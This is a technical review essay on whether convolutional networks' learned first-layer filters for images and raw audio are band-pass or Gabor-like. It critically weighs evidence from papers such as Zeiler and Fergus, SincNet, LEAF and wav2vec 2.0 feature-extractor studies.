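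The count depends on who is counting and why, even within one research group. In a follow-up paper, *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets*, Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022) built versions of AlexNet and ResNet-34 in which some first-layer filters had to be grey, band-pass and oriented. They chose the number by hand, based on what they had observed in ordinary training, using 32 of 64 filters for AlexNet and 24 of 64 for ResNet-34. These numbers are workable choices rather than measurements. The constrained networks classified ImageNet photographs slightly better than the ordinary ones, with error rates of 44.9% against 45.3% for AlexNet and 27.4% against 27.6% for ResNet-34. The group fixed the positions of the constrained filters in advance because nobody can predict which filters of an ordinary network will become striped.

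### The redesign by Zeiler and Fergus

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) criticised AlexNet's first-layer filters for covering mostly extremely high and extremely low frequencies, with little in between. Their visualisations of the second layer also showed artifacts, which they attributed to aliasing from the first layer's stride of 4. They judged the filters from images and did not publish frequency responses.

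They shrank the first-layer kernels from 11×11 to 7×7 and halved the stride to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the artifacts in the second layer disappeared. The table gives the error rates of single networks on the ImageNet validation photographs. Top-5 error counts a photograph as wrong only if the correct class is not among the network's five best guesses.

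| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as retrained by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

A combination of six redesigned networks, one with wider middle layers, reached a top-5 error of 14.8% on the test photographs, compared with 16.4% for AlexNet's combination of five.

This was an early case of someone inspecting filters, changing the design and getting a better classifier. It doesn't show that the missing middle frequencies had been hurting AlexNet, because kernel size and stride changed together and some sparse connections in later layers were replaced with dense ones. Halving the stride alone gives the second layer four times as many positions, which could improve accuracy regardless of which frequencies the filters pass. Zeiler and Fergus reported no network with only one of these changes, so we can't tell how much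 each contributed.

Zeiler and Fergus also noticed that a few first-layer filters came to dominate the rest during training, so they scaled down any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1. A plot that gives every filter the same contrast would hide such an imbalance. A layer can contain middle-frequency filters and still pass on little at those frequencies if those filters have small weights.

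### How well do Gabor functions fit?

Instead of judging by eye, one can fit a formula to each filter. A two-dimensional Gabor function is a wave under a bell-shaped window:

g(x, y) = A exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) cos(2πf x′ + φ),

where x′ and y′ are coordinates measured from the centre of the window and rotated by an angle θ. A fit adjusts eight numbers: the height A, the frequency f, the phase φ, the angle θ, the two widths and the two coordinates of the centre.

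Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, fitted this function to 64 learned filters of size 7×7. Their network classified greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. They kept the 48 filters that correlated best with their fitted functions, with a mean correlation of 92.61%. The filters covered the range of orientations fairly evenly. Most had high frequencies, but some had low ones.

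The selection makes the fit look better than it was for the whole layer. Bertoni and colleagues describe some of the learned filters as more complex in shape, neither Gabor-like nor bell-shaped, and ranking by correlation removes those. They did not report the mean correlation for all 64 filters. If the 16 rejected filters averaged 60%, for example, the overall mean would be about 84%. They also chose the cutoff of 48, so the study does not show that 75% of the filters were Gabor-like. They wanted to assign each filter an orientation for a later analysis of connections between filters, so it made sense to drop the ones without a clear orientation.

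Correlation also doesn't detect one kind of irregularity, an extra band at zero frequency. The NumPy function that Bertoni and colleagues used subtracts the mean of each array, so adding the same constant to all 49 weights of a filter doesn't change its correlation, even though the filter then passes constant brightness as well as its stripes. A filter with this extra band and another in the middle of the range could score 100%.

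Bertoni and colleagues also put a single 11×11 filter, followed by an activation function and batch normalisation, before the 64 filters to imitate a relay station between the eye and the visual cortex. Training turned this filter into a close match for a smoothed Laplacian, with a correlation of 93.67%. When they removed it, the next layer learned a mixture of Gabor-like and bell-shaped filters. So the added filter did some of the filtering that an ordinary first layer has to do, which made the 64 filters more uniformly striped. Strictly speaking, the 64 filters aren't first-layer filters, and their frequency responses don't directly describe what happens to the photograph.

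The available counts come from different rules and can't be averaged:

| Network | Treated as Gabor-like | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26 of 64 (41%) | band-pass behaviour |
| ResNet-34 | 22 of 64 (34%) | band-pass behaviour |
| Constrained AlexNet | 32 of 64 (50%) | hand-picked number |
| Constrained ResNet-34 | 24 of 64 (38%) | hand-picked number |
| CIFAR-10 network with front end | 48 of 64 (75%) | the 48 best fits |

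### Does convolution itself favour band-pass filters?

The usual explanation for striped filters is that photographs are full of edges and contours, so training produces filters that match them. In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Isma Hadji and Richard Wildes argue from three premises that the architecture causes the stripes and would do so whatever the training images.

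1. Waves are the eigenfunctions of convolution, meaning that convolution only multiplies each wave by a constant, so waves are a natural way to describe what a convolutional layer does.
2. A network has to work locally, because it matters where in the image something is. A wave extends over the whole image, so the network needs waves cut down by a window.
3. Training improves a network's representation by making it cover as much of the input data as possible, and windowed waves can cover any input.

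The derivation connects the first two premises. Take one dimension for simplicity, and let w be a symmetric window that is largest at its centre. The amount of frequency c in an input f near position x is the windowed Fourier transform

F(c, x) = ∫ f(a) w(a − x) e^(−ica) da.

Because w is symmetric, w(a − x) equals w(x − a). The exponential can be split into e^(ic(x − a)) and e^(−icx), and the second factor doesn't depend on a, so it moves outside the integral:

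F(c, x) = e^(−icx) (f ∗ g)(x), with g(x) = w(x) e^(icx).

So measuring local frequency content is a convolution with the filter g, apart from a change of phase. The frequency response of g is

G(u) = ∫ w(x) e^(−i(u − c)x) dx = W(u − c),

where W is the transform of the window. A smooth window is low-pass, and multiplying it by a wave moves its response from zero to c, which makes the filter band-pass. In an image, c has a horizontal and a vertical part, so the filter also has an orientation. If the window is a Gaussian bell, the result is a Gabor function.

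The mathematics is correct, but the argument's third premise is weak. Waves are eigenfunctions of convolution with every kernel, including a kernel of random numbers, so this property can't favour one kernel over another. Preserving the information in a patch doesn't require striped filters either. VGG16's first layer has 64 filters for patches of 27 numbers (3×3 pixels in three colours), and almost any 64 filters would preserve such a patch completely before the activation function. The same is true of the larger patches in vision transformers, a newer family of image models. The first layer of ViT-B/16 is a convolution with 16×16 kernels and a stride of 16, and it has 768 filters of 768 weights each. Any 768 linearly independent filters keep all the information in a patch, whether or not they are striped. The counts for AlexNet and ResNet-34 don't indicate how many of ViT-B/16's 768 filters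 are Gabor-like.

AlexNet is different because its 64 filters can't preserve all 363 numbers in an 11×11 colour patch. Which 64 filters cover the data best depends on which patterns are common in it, and this brings back the explanation that the argument was supposed to replace.

The best evidence for Hadji and Wildes's view is older work they cite by Linsker (1986), in which training on random noise produced oriented band-pass filters. This suggests that edges in photographs aren't the only cause of such filters. However, Linsker used Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. Hadji and Wildes didn't train a modern classifier on noise to see whether it also learns these filters.

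Hadji and Wildes's own evidence comes from the least-squares fits described earlier, in which they adjusted the centre frequency and window width for every convolutional filter of AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16. In AlexNet's first layer, the median root-mean-square error was below 0.04, and 95% of the errors were below 0.15. In later layers the median was below 0.02. For comparison, adding noise of about 6% of the range of an ideal filter's values produced an error of 0.04. The few filters with errors of 0.1 or more were flat or had no discernible structure, which they attribute to training that had apparently failed. That is plausible for a flat filter, but explaining poor fits this way makes the theory difficult to refute.

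The low errors in later layers may mean only that the weights are small, because the error is in the same units as the weights and Hadji and Wildes mention no rescaling. If a filter's weights are typically 0.03 in size, a formula that is zero everywhere has an error of about 0.03. Weights in deep layers can easily be that small. A common rule for starting values gives them a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of weights in a filter, or about 0.03 for a 3×3 filter with 256 input channels.

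In the first layers, the fit was worst for VGG16, better for ResNet50 and best for AlexNet. Hadji and Wildes suggest that this is because AlexNet has the largest first-layer kernels and VGG16 the smallest. Larger weights might also explain the larger errors, since the initialization rule gives standard deviations of 0.27 for VGG16, 0.12 for ResNet50 and 0.07 for AlexNet. But not all of these networks were initialized with that rule, and training changes the scale of the weights. Dividing each error by the size of the filter's weights would show whether weight scale explains the difference.

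The theory is hard to test on 3×3 kernels, even with a better error measure. With three taps in each direction, a window has only a centre and an edge. In one dimension, a Gabor function with free height, width, frequency and phase has four adjustable numbers to fit three taps. It matches them exactly whenever the middle tap is larger in absolute value than the average of its two neighbours, which is true of 61% of kernels with independent Gaussian taps. Hadji and Wildes's formula is a stricter test because it has fewer free numbers, but when its centre frequency is zero it becomes a plain bell shape, which is low-pass. A close fit doesn't show that a small kernel is band-pass unless the fitted frequency is also reported.

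One trained network contradicts the prediction. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained an ImageNet classifier whose first layer, like AlexNet's, had 11×11 kernels and a stride of 4. They found no Gabor filters in the first layer and saw them only in the third, where each unit draws on a region of 19×19 pixels. They judged this from pictures of the patterns each filter responds to, which for the first layer come straight from the weights.

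The network's top-1 error was 41.2%, close to the 40.7% reported for AlexNet, so failed training is unlikely to explain the missing stripes. Its second layer had 1×1 kernels, which only mix the outputs of the first-layer filters at each position. The stripes are probably missing because this mixing let the network build oriented patterns later, from first-layer filters that were not oriented. Springenberg and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but their network shows that large kernels and training on photographs are not enough to make first-layer filters Gabor-like.

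## What do filters learned from raw sound let through, and does imposing a shape help?

Learned filters for raw sound are easier to read than image filters. A mono recording has one channel, so each first-layer filter has a single frequency response, whereas the response of a colour-image filter depends on the mixture of colours in the input. Sound filters can also be much longer. A 400-tap filter at 16,000 samples per second covers 25 milliseconds, enough to separate frequencies about 40 hertz apart.

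Speech systems have traditionally started with a mel filter bank, a fixed set of band-pass filters whose spacing follows human pitch perception. The filters are narrow and closely spaced at low frequencies and become wider and farther apart as frequency increases. Gammatone filters, which imitate the inner ear, have a similar layout. People who train a network on raw waveforms usually want to know whether its first layer resembles one of these banks.

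### Do free filters become band-pass?

Many papers report what filters learned from raw sound let through, but the quality of the evidence varies a lot. *Estimating Phoneme Class Conditional Probabilities from Raw Speech Signal* (Palaz, Collobert and Magimai-Doss, 2013) plots the responses of five first-layer filters picked at random from a network that recognises speech sounds. It reports that each filter responds to different frequency bands, which could mean one band per filter or several. Picking at random avoids showing only the best-looking filters, but five are too few to describe a layer.

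Muckenhirn and colleagues later trained similar networks to recognise speakers. Ravanelli and Bengio, summarising the work of both groups, report that the filters taken together tend to favour low frequencies, and that their cumulative response sometimes peaks near the fundamental frequency of the voice.

The speech network of Sainath and colleagues is weaker evidence because its filters were already band-pass before training. *End-to-End Speech Recognition From the Raw Waveform* (2018) describes the network's front end as 40 filters initialized as gammatones.

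von Platen and colleagues started from random weights, so their result means more. They trained networks with 64 first-layer filters on 18 hours of noisy speech, and found narrow band-pass filters with ear-like spacing for both 50-tap and 400-tap kernels. Some of the 400-tap filters used only a small part of their length and had weights near zero elsewhere. The extra length didn't help: at the same stride, the network with 400 taps got 20.2% of words wrong and the one with 50 taps got 19.3%.

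They also built a network with three parallel sets of 50-tap filters, each set with a different stride. Each filter still concentrated on one part of the spectrum, but the centre frequencies no longer followed the mel scale. This network had a word error rate of 17.1%, compared with 18.1% for a network that used mel features, so departing from the mel spacing did not visibly hurt accuracy here.

The evidence from environmental sound is similar. *Understanding Audio Pattern Using Convolutional Neural Network From Raw Waveforms* trained 72-tap filters on 8,732 clips of sounds such as street noise and dog barks, each up to four seconds long, at 8,000 samples per second. Most centre frequencies were below 2,500 hertz, and their spacing was close to exponential. *End-to-End Environmental Sound Classification using a 1D Convolutional Neural Network* also found roughly logarithmic spacing. However,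 its plot shows a version of the network with 64 first-layer filters, not the slightly more accurate version with 16 that was used in the experiments.

The spacing seems to depend on the recordings. When Sarkar and colleagues trained networks on the calls of marmosets, small monkeys with high-pitched voices, the cumulative response emphasised frequencies from 4,000 or 5,000 hertz upwards. At higher sampling rates it also emphasised frequencies around 10,000 hertz and above. A network that simply spaced its filters as the human ear does would have put most of them at much lower frequencies.

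Some free filters are not even loosely band-pass. In *Towards Universal End-to-End Affect Recognition from Multilingual Speech by ConvNets* (2019), about a third of the filters on the raw waveform had their peak at 0 hertz, as did more than half of the filters on the squared waveform. The paper suggests that these filters capture the energy of the signal. That explanation fits the squared waveform, whose running average is the local energy, better than the raw waveform, whose average is close to zero.

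*DeepVOX* (2020), a speaker-recognition network, has a cumulative frequency response in its first three layers that peaks at 0–800 and 1,500–3,000 hertz. The paper matches these ranges to the pitch and resonances of the voice. Because a cumulative response combines many filters, the two peaks may come from separate single-band filters.

### SincNet: two numbers per filter

Ravanelli and Bengio designed SincNet so that its first-layer filters could only be band-pass. An ideal band-pass filter passes all frequencies between f₁ and f₂ unchanged and blocks the rest. Its response is that of an ideal low-pass filter with cutoff f₂ minus that of one with cutoff f₁. The inverse Fourier transform turns a low-pass response into taps. With frequencies in cycles per sample, a cutoff f gives

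∫ e^(i2πun) du = sin(2πfn)/(πn) = 2f sinc(2πfn), integrated from u = −f to f,

where sinc(x) = sin(x)/x. Subtracting the two low-pass filters gives the band-pass filter

g[n] = 2f₂ sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ sinc(2πf₁n), with n = 0 at the middle tap.

Training adjusts only f₁ and f₂, and the network computes the taps from them. Absolute values in the code keep f₁ from going below zero and f₂ from going below f₁. The layer doesn't learn a gain for each filter, because later layers can weight the outputs.

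The formula also changes how training adjusts a filter. The derivative of g[n] with respect to f₂ is 2cos(2πf₂n), so a small step in f₂ changes nearly every tap, in proportion to that cosine. The gradient for f₂ is the sum of the gradients of all the taps, weighted by the same cosine. In an ordinary layer, training adjusts each tap separately.

An ideal band-pass filter would need infinitely many taps. Cutting the list off causes ripples inside the band and leakage outside it, so SincNet multiplies the taps by a Hamming window,

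w[n] = 0.54 − 0.46 cos(2πn/L),

where n now counts from the first tap and L is the number of taps. The window fades the filter out towards both ends. Ravanelli and Bengio used 251 taps, or about 16 milliseconds. At that length the window makes each edge of the band roughly 200 hertz wide, so the narrowest filters are humps and not rectangles. They tried other common windows and saw no significant difference in performance.

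The full layer has 80 filters with two learned numbers each, 160 in total, compared with 20,080 in an ordinary layer of the same size. The comparison network had the same architecture, but the filters in its first layer were unconstrained. The speaker identification experiments used recordings of 462 people from TIMIT and 2,484 from LibriSpeech, two collections of read English speech.

The plots show example filters from the LibriSpeech networks side by side. SincNet's filters have clean bands. The first ordinary filter's response looks noisy, and the third has several bands. The plots run from 0 to 4,000 hertz, which leaves out the upper half of the range.

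SincNet's cumulative response has three clear peaks: one in the range of voice pitch (on average 133 hertz for men and 234 for women), one near 500 hertz, and one from 900 to 1,400 hertz. Ravanelli and Bengio link the upper two to formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels. The free network's cumulative response is also stronger at low frequencies, but it has no clear formant peaks.

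The table shows the error rates from their experiments. Speaker verification means deciding whether a voice belongs to a claimed person, and its error rate is measured at the threshold where the rates of false acceptance and false rejection are equal. DIRHA is a set of recordings made in a home, at a distance from the speaker.

| Task | Mel features | Free filters | SincNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identification, TIMIT | 0.86% | 1.65% | 0.85% |
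| Speaker identification, LibriSpeech | 1.55% | 1.00% | 0.96% |
| Speaker verification, LibriSpeech | 0.60% | 0.58% | 0.51% |
| Speech recognition, TIMIT (speech sounds) | 18.3% | 18.1% | 17.2% |
| Speech recognition, DIRHA (words) | 40.1% | 40.0% | 37.2% |

### What the SincNet results support

In speaker identification on TIMIT, SincNet halves the free network's error, but the difference is only about 11 sentences. The test set has 1,386 sentences, three per person, of which the free network got about 23 wrong and SincNet about 12. A network using ordinary mel features did as well as SincNet. On LibriSpeech, the free network came within 0.04 percentage points of SincNet, though it needed 1,800 passes through the data instead of 1,200.

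The speech-recognition results are more convincing because SincNet's advantages, 0.9 points on TIMIT and 2.8 points on DIRHA, are far larger than the variation between training runs. Ravanelli and Bengio trained each network five times from different random seeds, and the standard deviations were between 0.15 and 0.2 points.

There is much less evidence about filter shapes. The noisy filter and the multi-band filter are chosen examples, and Ravanelli and Bengio don't report what proportion of the 80 filters looked like them. They say only that the free network "does not always" learn a well-defined response.

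The networks also had little training data, with 12 to 15 seconds of LibriSpeech per speaker, or about 8 to 10 hours in total. Ravanelli and Bengio chose this amount because real speaker-recognition systems often have to work with very short recordings. Their plots therefore show what unconstrained filters look like when training data is scarce.

The two networks' filters also had different starting points. SincNet's cutoffs started at the values of a mel filter bank, so it had a sensible set of filters, many of them at low frequencies, before training began. Ravanelli and Bengio mention that the cutoffs could start at random instead, but they report no results for that version, or for a free network whose taps started as mel-scale sinc filters. Any of the gains in the table could therefore come from the shape, the starting point or both. So could the peaks in the cumulative response, because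 the paper doesn't plot the starting bank next to the trained one.

They offer two explanations for irregular filters. One is a lack of training samples, and the other is vanishing gradients, where the signal used to update the weights shrinks as it passes back through the layers and is weakest at the first. They didn't test either explanation separately, which would have required training the same free network on more data or with fewer layers above the first.

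One of their own experiments counts against a strong version of the gradient explanation. They added heavy noise to TIMIT between 2,000 and 2,500 hertz and tracked the cumulative responses during training. After one hour of speech, SincNet's response already had a dip in the noisy band, while the free network had only learned to emphasise low frequencies. By the end of training, both had a clear gap there. The free filters therefore received enough of the training signal to remove a band, but took longer to do so. Ravanelli and Bengio (2018), in *Speech and Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet*, add that the finished networks still looked rather different, with several SincNet filters between 500 and 2,000 hertz, a region the free network used less.

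### Separating the shape from the starting point

*LEAF* (Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues, 2021) reports on a layer of 40 complex-valued filters, each with 401 taps, initialized to give practically the same output as a mel filter bank. Training could then change every tap. The trained filters were scattered widely across the frequency axis, also responded to negative frequencies, and were "very spiky rather than smooth".

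These filters were smooth before training, so the spikes came from training, not from a random start. SincNet's mel-scale initialization would therefore probably not have kept its filters clean without the formula. Zeghidour and colleagues blame the large number of free weights, which they say makes the layer prone to overfitting. That fits the lack-of-samples explanation, but they didn't vary the amount of data to check it.

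LEAF, their own design, uses Gabor filters:

φ(t) = e^(i2πηt) × e^(−t²/2σ²) / (√(2π) σ).

Training adjusts each LEAF filter's centre frequency η and width σ. Its frequency response is a single bell-shaped curve centred on η, with a bandwidth of 1/σ, so the filter cannot become multi-band. The layer squares the magnitude of the output, which gives the strength of the sound in that band and barely changes when the sound shifts slightly in time. It then smooths and compresses the result, and training adjusts those steps too.

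"LEAF: A Learnable Frontend for Audio Classification" compares LEAF with a fixed mel filter bank, the original SincNet and an earlier design whose free filters also start on the mel scale. Across eight tasks, from birdsong to spoken commands, average accuracy was 76.9% for LEAF, 73.9% for mel, 73.1% for SincNet and 72.9% for free filters. SincNet, which imposes a clean shape on its filters, did only about as well on average as the free filters, which suggests that a clean shape isn't generally valuable.

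Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. SincNet identified speakers correctly 43.5% of the time and the free filters 25.3%. In emotion recognition the order was reversed, with 44.2% for SincNet and 57.1% for the free filters. Sharp bands may suit speaker recognition, which is what Ravanelli and Bengio designed SincNet for, but the two front ends also differ in how they smooth and compress their outputs, and those steps can have a large effect on scores. When Zeghidour and colleagues gave SincNet LEAF's smoothing and normalisation but kept its sinc filters, its score on AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds, rose from 2.48 to 2.58. LEAF itself scored 2.63 and mel 2.61.

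The same issue affects LEAF's lead over mel. Zeghidour and colleagues tested both with a plain logarithm and with two versions of per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), which divides each channel by its own recent loudness before compressing it. These are the average accuracies on the eight tasks:

| Front end | Logarithm | PCEN | PCEN with learned smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mel filters | 73.9% | 76.4% | 76.0% |
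| LEAF's Gabor filters | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.9% |

Changing the compression while keeping the same filters (along the top row) raises accuracy by more than two points. Learning the positions of the bands (down a column) adds between 0 and 0.9 points, with an uncertainty of about 0.8 on each figure. So most of LEAF's three-point advantage over the usual mel features comes from compression.

*EfficientLEAF* (Schlüter and Gutenbrunner, 2022) matched LEAF's accuracy with 3% of the computation, but neither version consistently beat fixed mel filters on six tasks. LEAF's centre frequencies also stay close to their starting values, apart from some extension at both ends of the range. *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn* (2023) examines how sensitive such filters are to those starting values.

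Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *PF-Net*, loosened the shape instead. A PF-Net filter has a response made of straight segments between points whose frequencies and heights are both learned:

G(f) = h_k + (f − f_k)(h_{k+1} − h_k)/(f_{k+1} − f_k), for f between f_k and f_{k+1}.

With five points in each of 80 filters, the layer has 800 learned numbers. The heights start within 0.1 of 1, so each filter begins as almost the same rectangle as in SincNet, with frequencies on the mel scale. Training can then tilt or dent the top of the band, and the formula allows a dent deep enough to split the band in two.

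PF-Net's error in speaker identification was 0.72% on TIMIT and 0.77% on LibriSpeech, compared with 0.85% and 0.96% for SincNet. On TIMIT the difference is about two test sentences. The comparison figures all match Ravanelli and Bengio's to the second decimal, so Li and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining the networks. They also trained PF-Net on LibriSpeech for 2,900 rounds, while SincNet converged in 1,200. The result is weak evidence that looser shapes are better, but it gives no reason to think that a strict rectangle is what helps.

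### With a hundred times more speech

In *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor*, Vieting, Schlüter and Ney (2023) studied free filters trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech, about a hundred times as much as in the SincNet experiments. They trained two designs from scratch as the front end of a speech recogniser. One has 150 first-layer filters with 160 taps each. The other, from the widely used speech model wav2vec 2.0, has 512 filters with ten taps each.

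Most of the 160-tap filters became band-pass and resembled a gammatone bank, with wider bands at higher frequencies. However, they blocked frequencies outside the band less well than gammatone filters, and several had no clear band. A shortage of data can't fully explain irregular filters if some remain after 960 hours. A shortage doesn't always produce them either, since von Platen and colleagues reported narrow band-pass filters after 18 hours.

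The ten-tap filters were less regular. They had wide bands, which is partly unavoidable in such short filters, and several had more than one band. About 14% peaked at 0 hertz and another 10% at 8,000 hertz, the Nyquist frequency. These are among the few counts in this literature, and they need to be compared with untrained filters. When the ten taps are independent Gaussian values, the DFT without zero-padding peaks at 0 hertz in about 17% of filters and at the Nyquist frequency in another 17%. A finer frequency grid lowers both figures somewhat. Peaks at the two ends are therefore about as common as expected by chance, and don't show that training favoured those frequencies.

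Vieting and colleagues also plotted the first-layer responses of a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on unlabelled speech. These responses looked very similar to those of the version trained on transcripts, so the irregular shapes are not specific to one training objective.

Researchers disagree about how the complete wav2vec 2.0 encoder, which has seven convolutional layers, spaces frequencies. *Opening the Black Box of wav2vec Feature Encoder* (2022) fed it pure tones from 10 to 8,000 hertz and found their representations evenly spaced, unlike the mel scale. Vieting and colleagues applied the same idea to their own trained encoder and found the spacing less linear.

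A later paper from the same group, *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, trained both designs again on the same 960 hours, along with a new one whose first layer has 128 filters of 256 taps. The new filters also became band-pass and gammatone-like. The layer of 150 filters appeared to have fewer unused filters than in 2023. Longer training may explain this, since it ran for 100 passes through the data instead of 20. But those filters were also longer (256 taps instead of 160), and the optimiser and data augmentation had changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change.

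The paper also compared ways of initializing the filters in a network with 80 first-layer filters. Word error rates were 2.9% on the easier test recordings and 5.9% on the harder ones, whether the filters started at random or as gammatones. Gammatone filters that were kept fixed during training gave 3.0% and 5.9%. Ordinary mel features did slightly better than all three, with 2.7% and 5.6%. With this much data, neither the filters' starting shape nor whether training could change it made much difference to accuracy.

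*Evaluating the Representation of Vowels in Wav2Vec Feature Extractor* (2025) tests how well the outputs of each convolutional layer in wav2vec 2.0 separate front vowels from back vowels. This measures what information is available at each layer, but doesn't show which frequencies a filter passes.

### Does the network use the irregular filters?

Vieting and colleagues tested this on the layer of 150 filters. They ranked the filters from sharp to flat by the peak-to-mean ratio of their frequency responses, then set some to zero in the trained network and measured the word error rate on harder recordings. The rate was 7.0% before any filters were removed.

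Removing the 20 flattest filters changed the error by less than 0.1 points. Removing the 50 flattest, a third of the layer, raised the error to 7.7%. Removing just five of the sharpest filters clearly increased it. Vieting and colleagues concluded that the wideband filters carry no valuable information and result from imperfect training.

This is the most direct evidence that some irregular filters don't matter, but it applies only to flat ones. A filter that passes two narrow bands, each covering 5% of the range, has the same peak-to-mean ratio as one that passes a single band covering 10%. Multi-band filters like those Ravanelli and Bengio showed could therefore rank among the sharp filters, whose removal did harm. Because the test doesn't separate them from clean single-band filters, it can't show whether they are as useful.

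Removing flat filters may also have had little effect because they are redundant or weak rather than badly trained. Each passes all frequencies about equally, so several carry overlapping information and the rest can make up for any that are removed, whereas a sharp filter may be the only one that covers its band. Flat filters may also have small weights, which the ratio ignores.

Vieting and colleagues ran this test only on the 160-tap filters, so the result can't be assumed to hold for the ten-tap filters of wav2vec 2.0, which can only have wide bands.

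### Networks with three-tap filters

Some networks don't use band-pass filters in the first layer. *Raw Waveform-based Audio Classification Using Sample-level CNN Architectures* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2017) describes SampleCNN, whose filters have only two or three taps. Filters this short can separate low frequencies from high ones but can't isolate a narrow range, so any finer selectivity has to come from stacking layers.

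Because the responses of single filters are so uninformative here, Lee and colleagues used activation maximisation. They started from 729 samples of random noise and repeatedly adjusted them to increase the output of one filter. They took the spectrum of each resulting waveform and sorted the filters by the frequency of its highest peak. They chose 729 because it is 3⁶, which leaves exactly one output value after six layers that each shrink the input by a factor of three.

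For a single linear filter at one position, this method would recover the ordinary magnitude response. The input of a given energy that maximises a weighted sum is proportional to the weights, so its spectrum has the same magnitudes as the filter's response, up to scale. This no longer holds after activation functions and pooling. The spectrum then describes one input that excites the filter. That input may depend on the initial noise, and other inputs might excite the filter as strongly.

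Lee and colleagues trained the same type of network on 15,244 music clips, 57,929 spoken commands and 45,313 recordings of traffic and warning sounds. In all three cases, the frequencies the filters responded to most strongly followed a roughly logarithmic scale, similar to the mel scale. The networks trained on traffic and warning sounds had simpler patterns and more filters at low frequencies. Those trained on music had more low-frequency filters than those trained on speech.

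A mel-like arrangement can arise from layers of tiny, unconstrained filters, even though none of them responds to only a narrow frequency band. An enhanced version of SampleCNN, which Lee and colleagues say learned similar patterns, came close to the best published results on music and speech commands. Good performance therefore doesn't require clean bands in the first layer.

### What readability by construction shows

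SincNet's formula makes its filters band-pass before training and keeps them band-pass on any data, so their regular shape is not evidence of what the task requires. The learned cutoffs do carry information. For example, the gap between 2,000 and 2,500 hertz in the noise experiment came from the data, and it is visible in the list of 160 cutoffs.

Restricting filters to a formula also hides any structure the formula can't express. *Learning Filterbanks from Raw Speech for Phone Recognition* let filters train freely from a mel-scale start and found that their taps became asymmetric in time. A sinc filter is symmetric in time by design, so it can't show this asymmetry. It also passes only one band, so if a task needs two bands at once, SincNet has to use a separate filter for each and add their outputs in a later layer. The first layer will look clean whether or not the later layer adds them.

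Unused filters are also harder to spot in SincNet. In a free layer, a flat response can hint that the network makes little use of a filter, as in the removal experiment. A SincNet filter always has two cutoffs and a neat band between them, so its response doesn't show whether later layers use it.

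## Can filters in deeper layers be read in the same way?

A kernel's Fourier transform is as easy to compute in the tenth layer as in the first, but harder to interpret. The input to a deeper kernel is a feature map, so a "low frequency" is a slow change across that map and not necessarily across the original image. Each output channel also sums the results of dozens or hundreds of kernels, so no single kernel determines it.

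### The sum over input channels

If the input channels have spectra X_c, the spectrum of one output channel before the activation function is

Y(u, v) = Σ H_c(u, v) X_c(u, v), summed over all input channels c,

plus the bias, which affects only zero frequency. Each term is a complex number with its own phase. For two channels,

|Y|² = |H₁X₁|² + |H₂X₂|² + 2|H₁X₁||H₂X₂| cos(θ₁ − θ₂),

where θ_c is the phase of H_c plus the phase of X_c. Depending on these phases, which magnitude plots leave out, two equal waves can double or cancel.

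Reading each kernel separately can be misleading, because the filter they form together depends on the feature maps they receive. For example, the one-dimensional kernels [1, 1, 0]/2 and [0, −1, −1]/2 are both low-pass filters with the same magnitude response, cos(ω/2). If both channels carry the same signal, the layer in effect applies the sum of the kernels, [1, 0, −1]/2, which is band-pass. This combined filter blocks a constant input, although each kernel passes it in full. It also passes a wave at half the Nyquist frequency at full amplitude, although each kernel reduces that wave to 71%. If the second channel instead carries the negative of the first, the combined filter is [1, 2, 1]/2, which is low-pass.

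If 64 input channels make contributions of equal size, the total is 64 times one contribution when all are in phase, but typically only about eight times when the phases are unrelated.

Without activation functions, two layers would act together as a single filter. If each channel is the original signal S after a filter with response F_c, then X_c = F_c S, and the combined response is Σ H_c F_c. This no longer holds when there is an activation function between the layers. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, also gives every feature map a positive average unless the map is zero everywhere. Kernels that follow a ReLU therefore usually receive a strong constant component, so their response at zero frequency (the sum of their weights) strongly affects their output.

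### Kernels in a turbulence network

Despite these difficulties, researchers have used Fourier transforms to interpret deep kernels in networks for fluid flow. Simulating turbulence in full detail takes a lot of computation, so engineers often compute the flow on a coarse grid and add a correction for eddies too small for the grid to capture. Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, studied a network that predicts this correction from two 128×128 maps of a two-dimensional flow. The network has 11 convolutional layers and never shrinks its feature maps, so a given frequency corresponds to the same spatial scale at every depth. Each of the nine hidden layers has 64×64 = 4,096 kernels of size 5×5.

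Subel and colleagues gained no physical insight from looking at the weights directly. They padded each kernel with zeros to 128×128, which puts its response on the same frequency grid as the feature maps, and grouped similar spectra with k-means clustering. They describe the learned kernels as a combination of low-, band- and high-pass filters.

A k-means cluster centre is the average of its members, so it can look smooth even if the individual kernels are irregular, just as a cumulative response can. The clusters show which broad shapes are common, but not how regular each kernel is.

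Subel and colleagues got more informative results by retraining the network for a different flow. They used a tenth of the original amount of data, 200 snapshots instead of 2,000, and tried three pairs of flows:

- from decaying turbulence to turbulence that a steady force keeps going
- from a Reynolds number (a measure of how strongly inertia outweighs viscosity) of 1,000 to one of 100,000
- from a force with a fine pattern to one with a pattern about six times coarser.

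Retraining a single layer while keeping the others fixed worked best with layer 2 in all three pairs. Retraining layer 10 was useless for the move from decaying to forced turbulence, but for the change in the force's pattern it worked almost as well as retraining layer 2 when the network was running inside a simulation.

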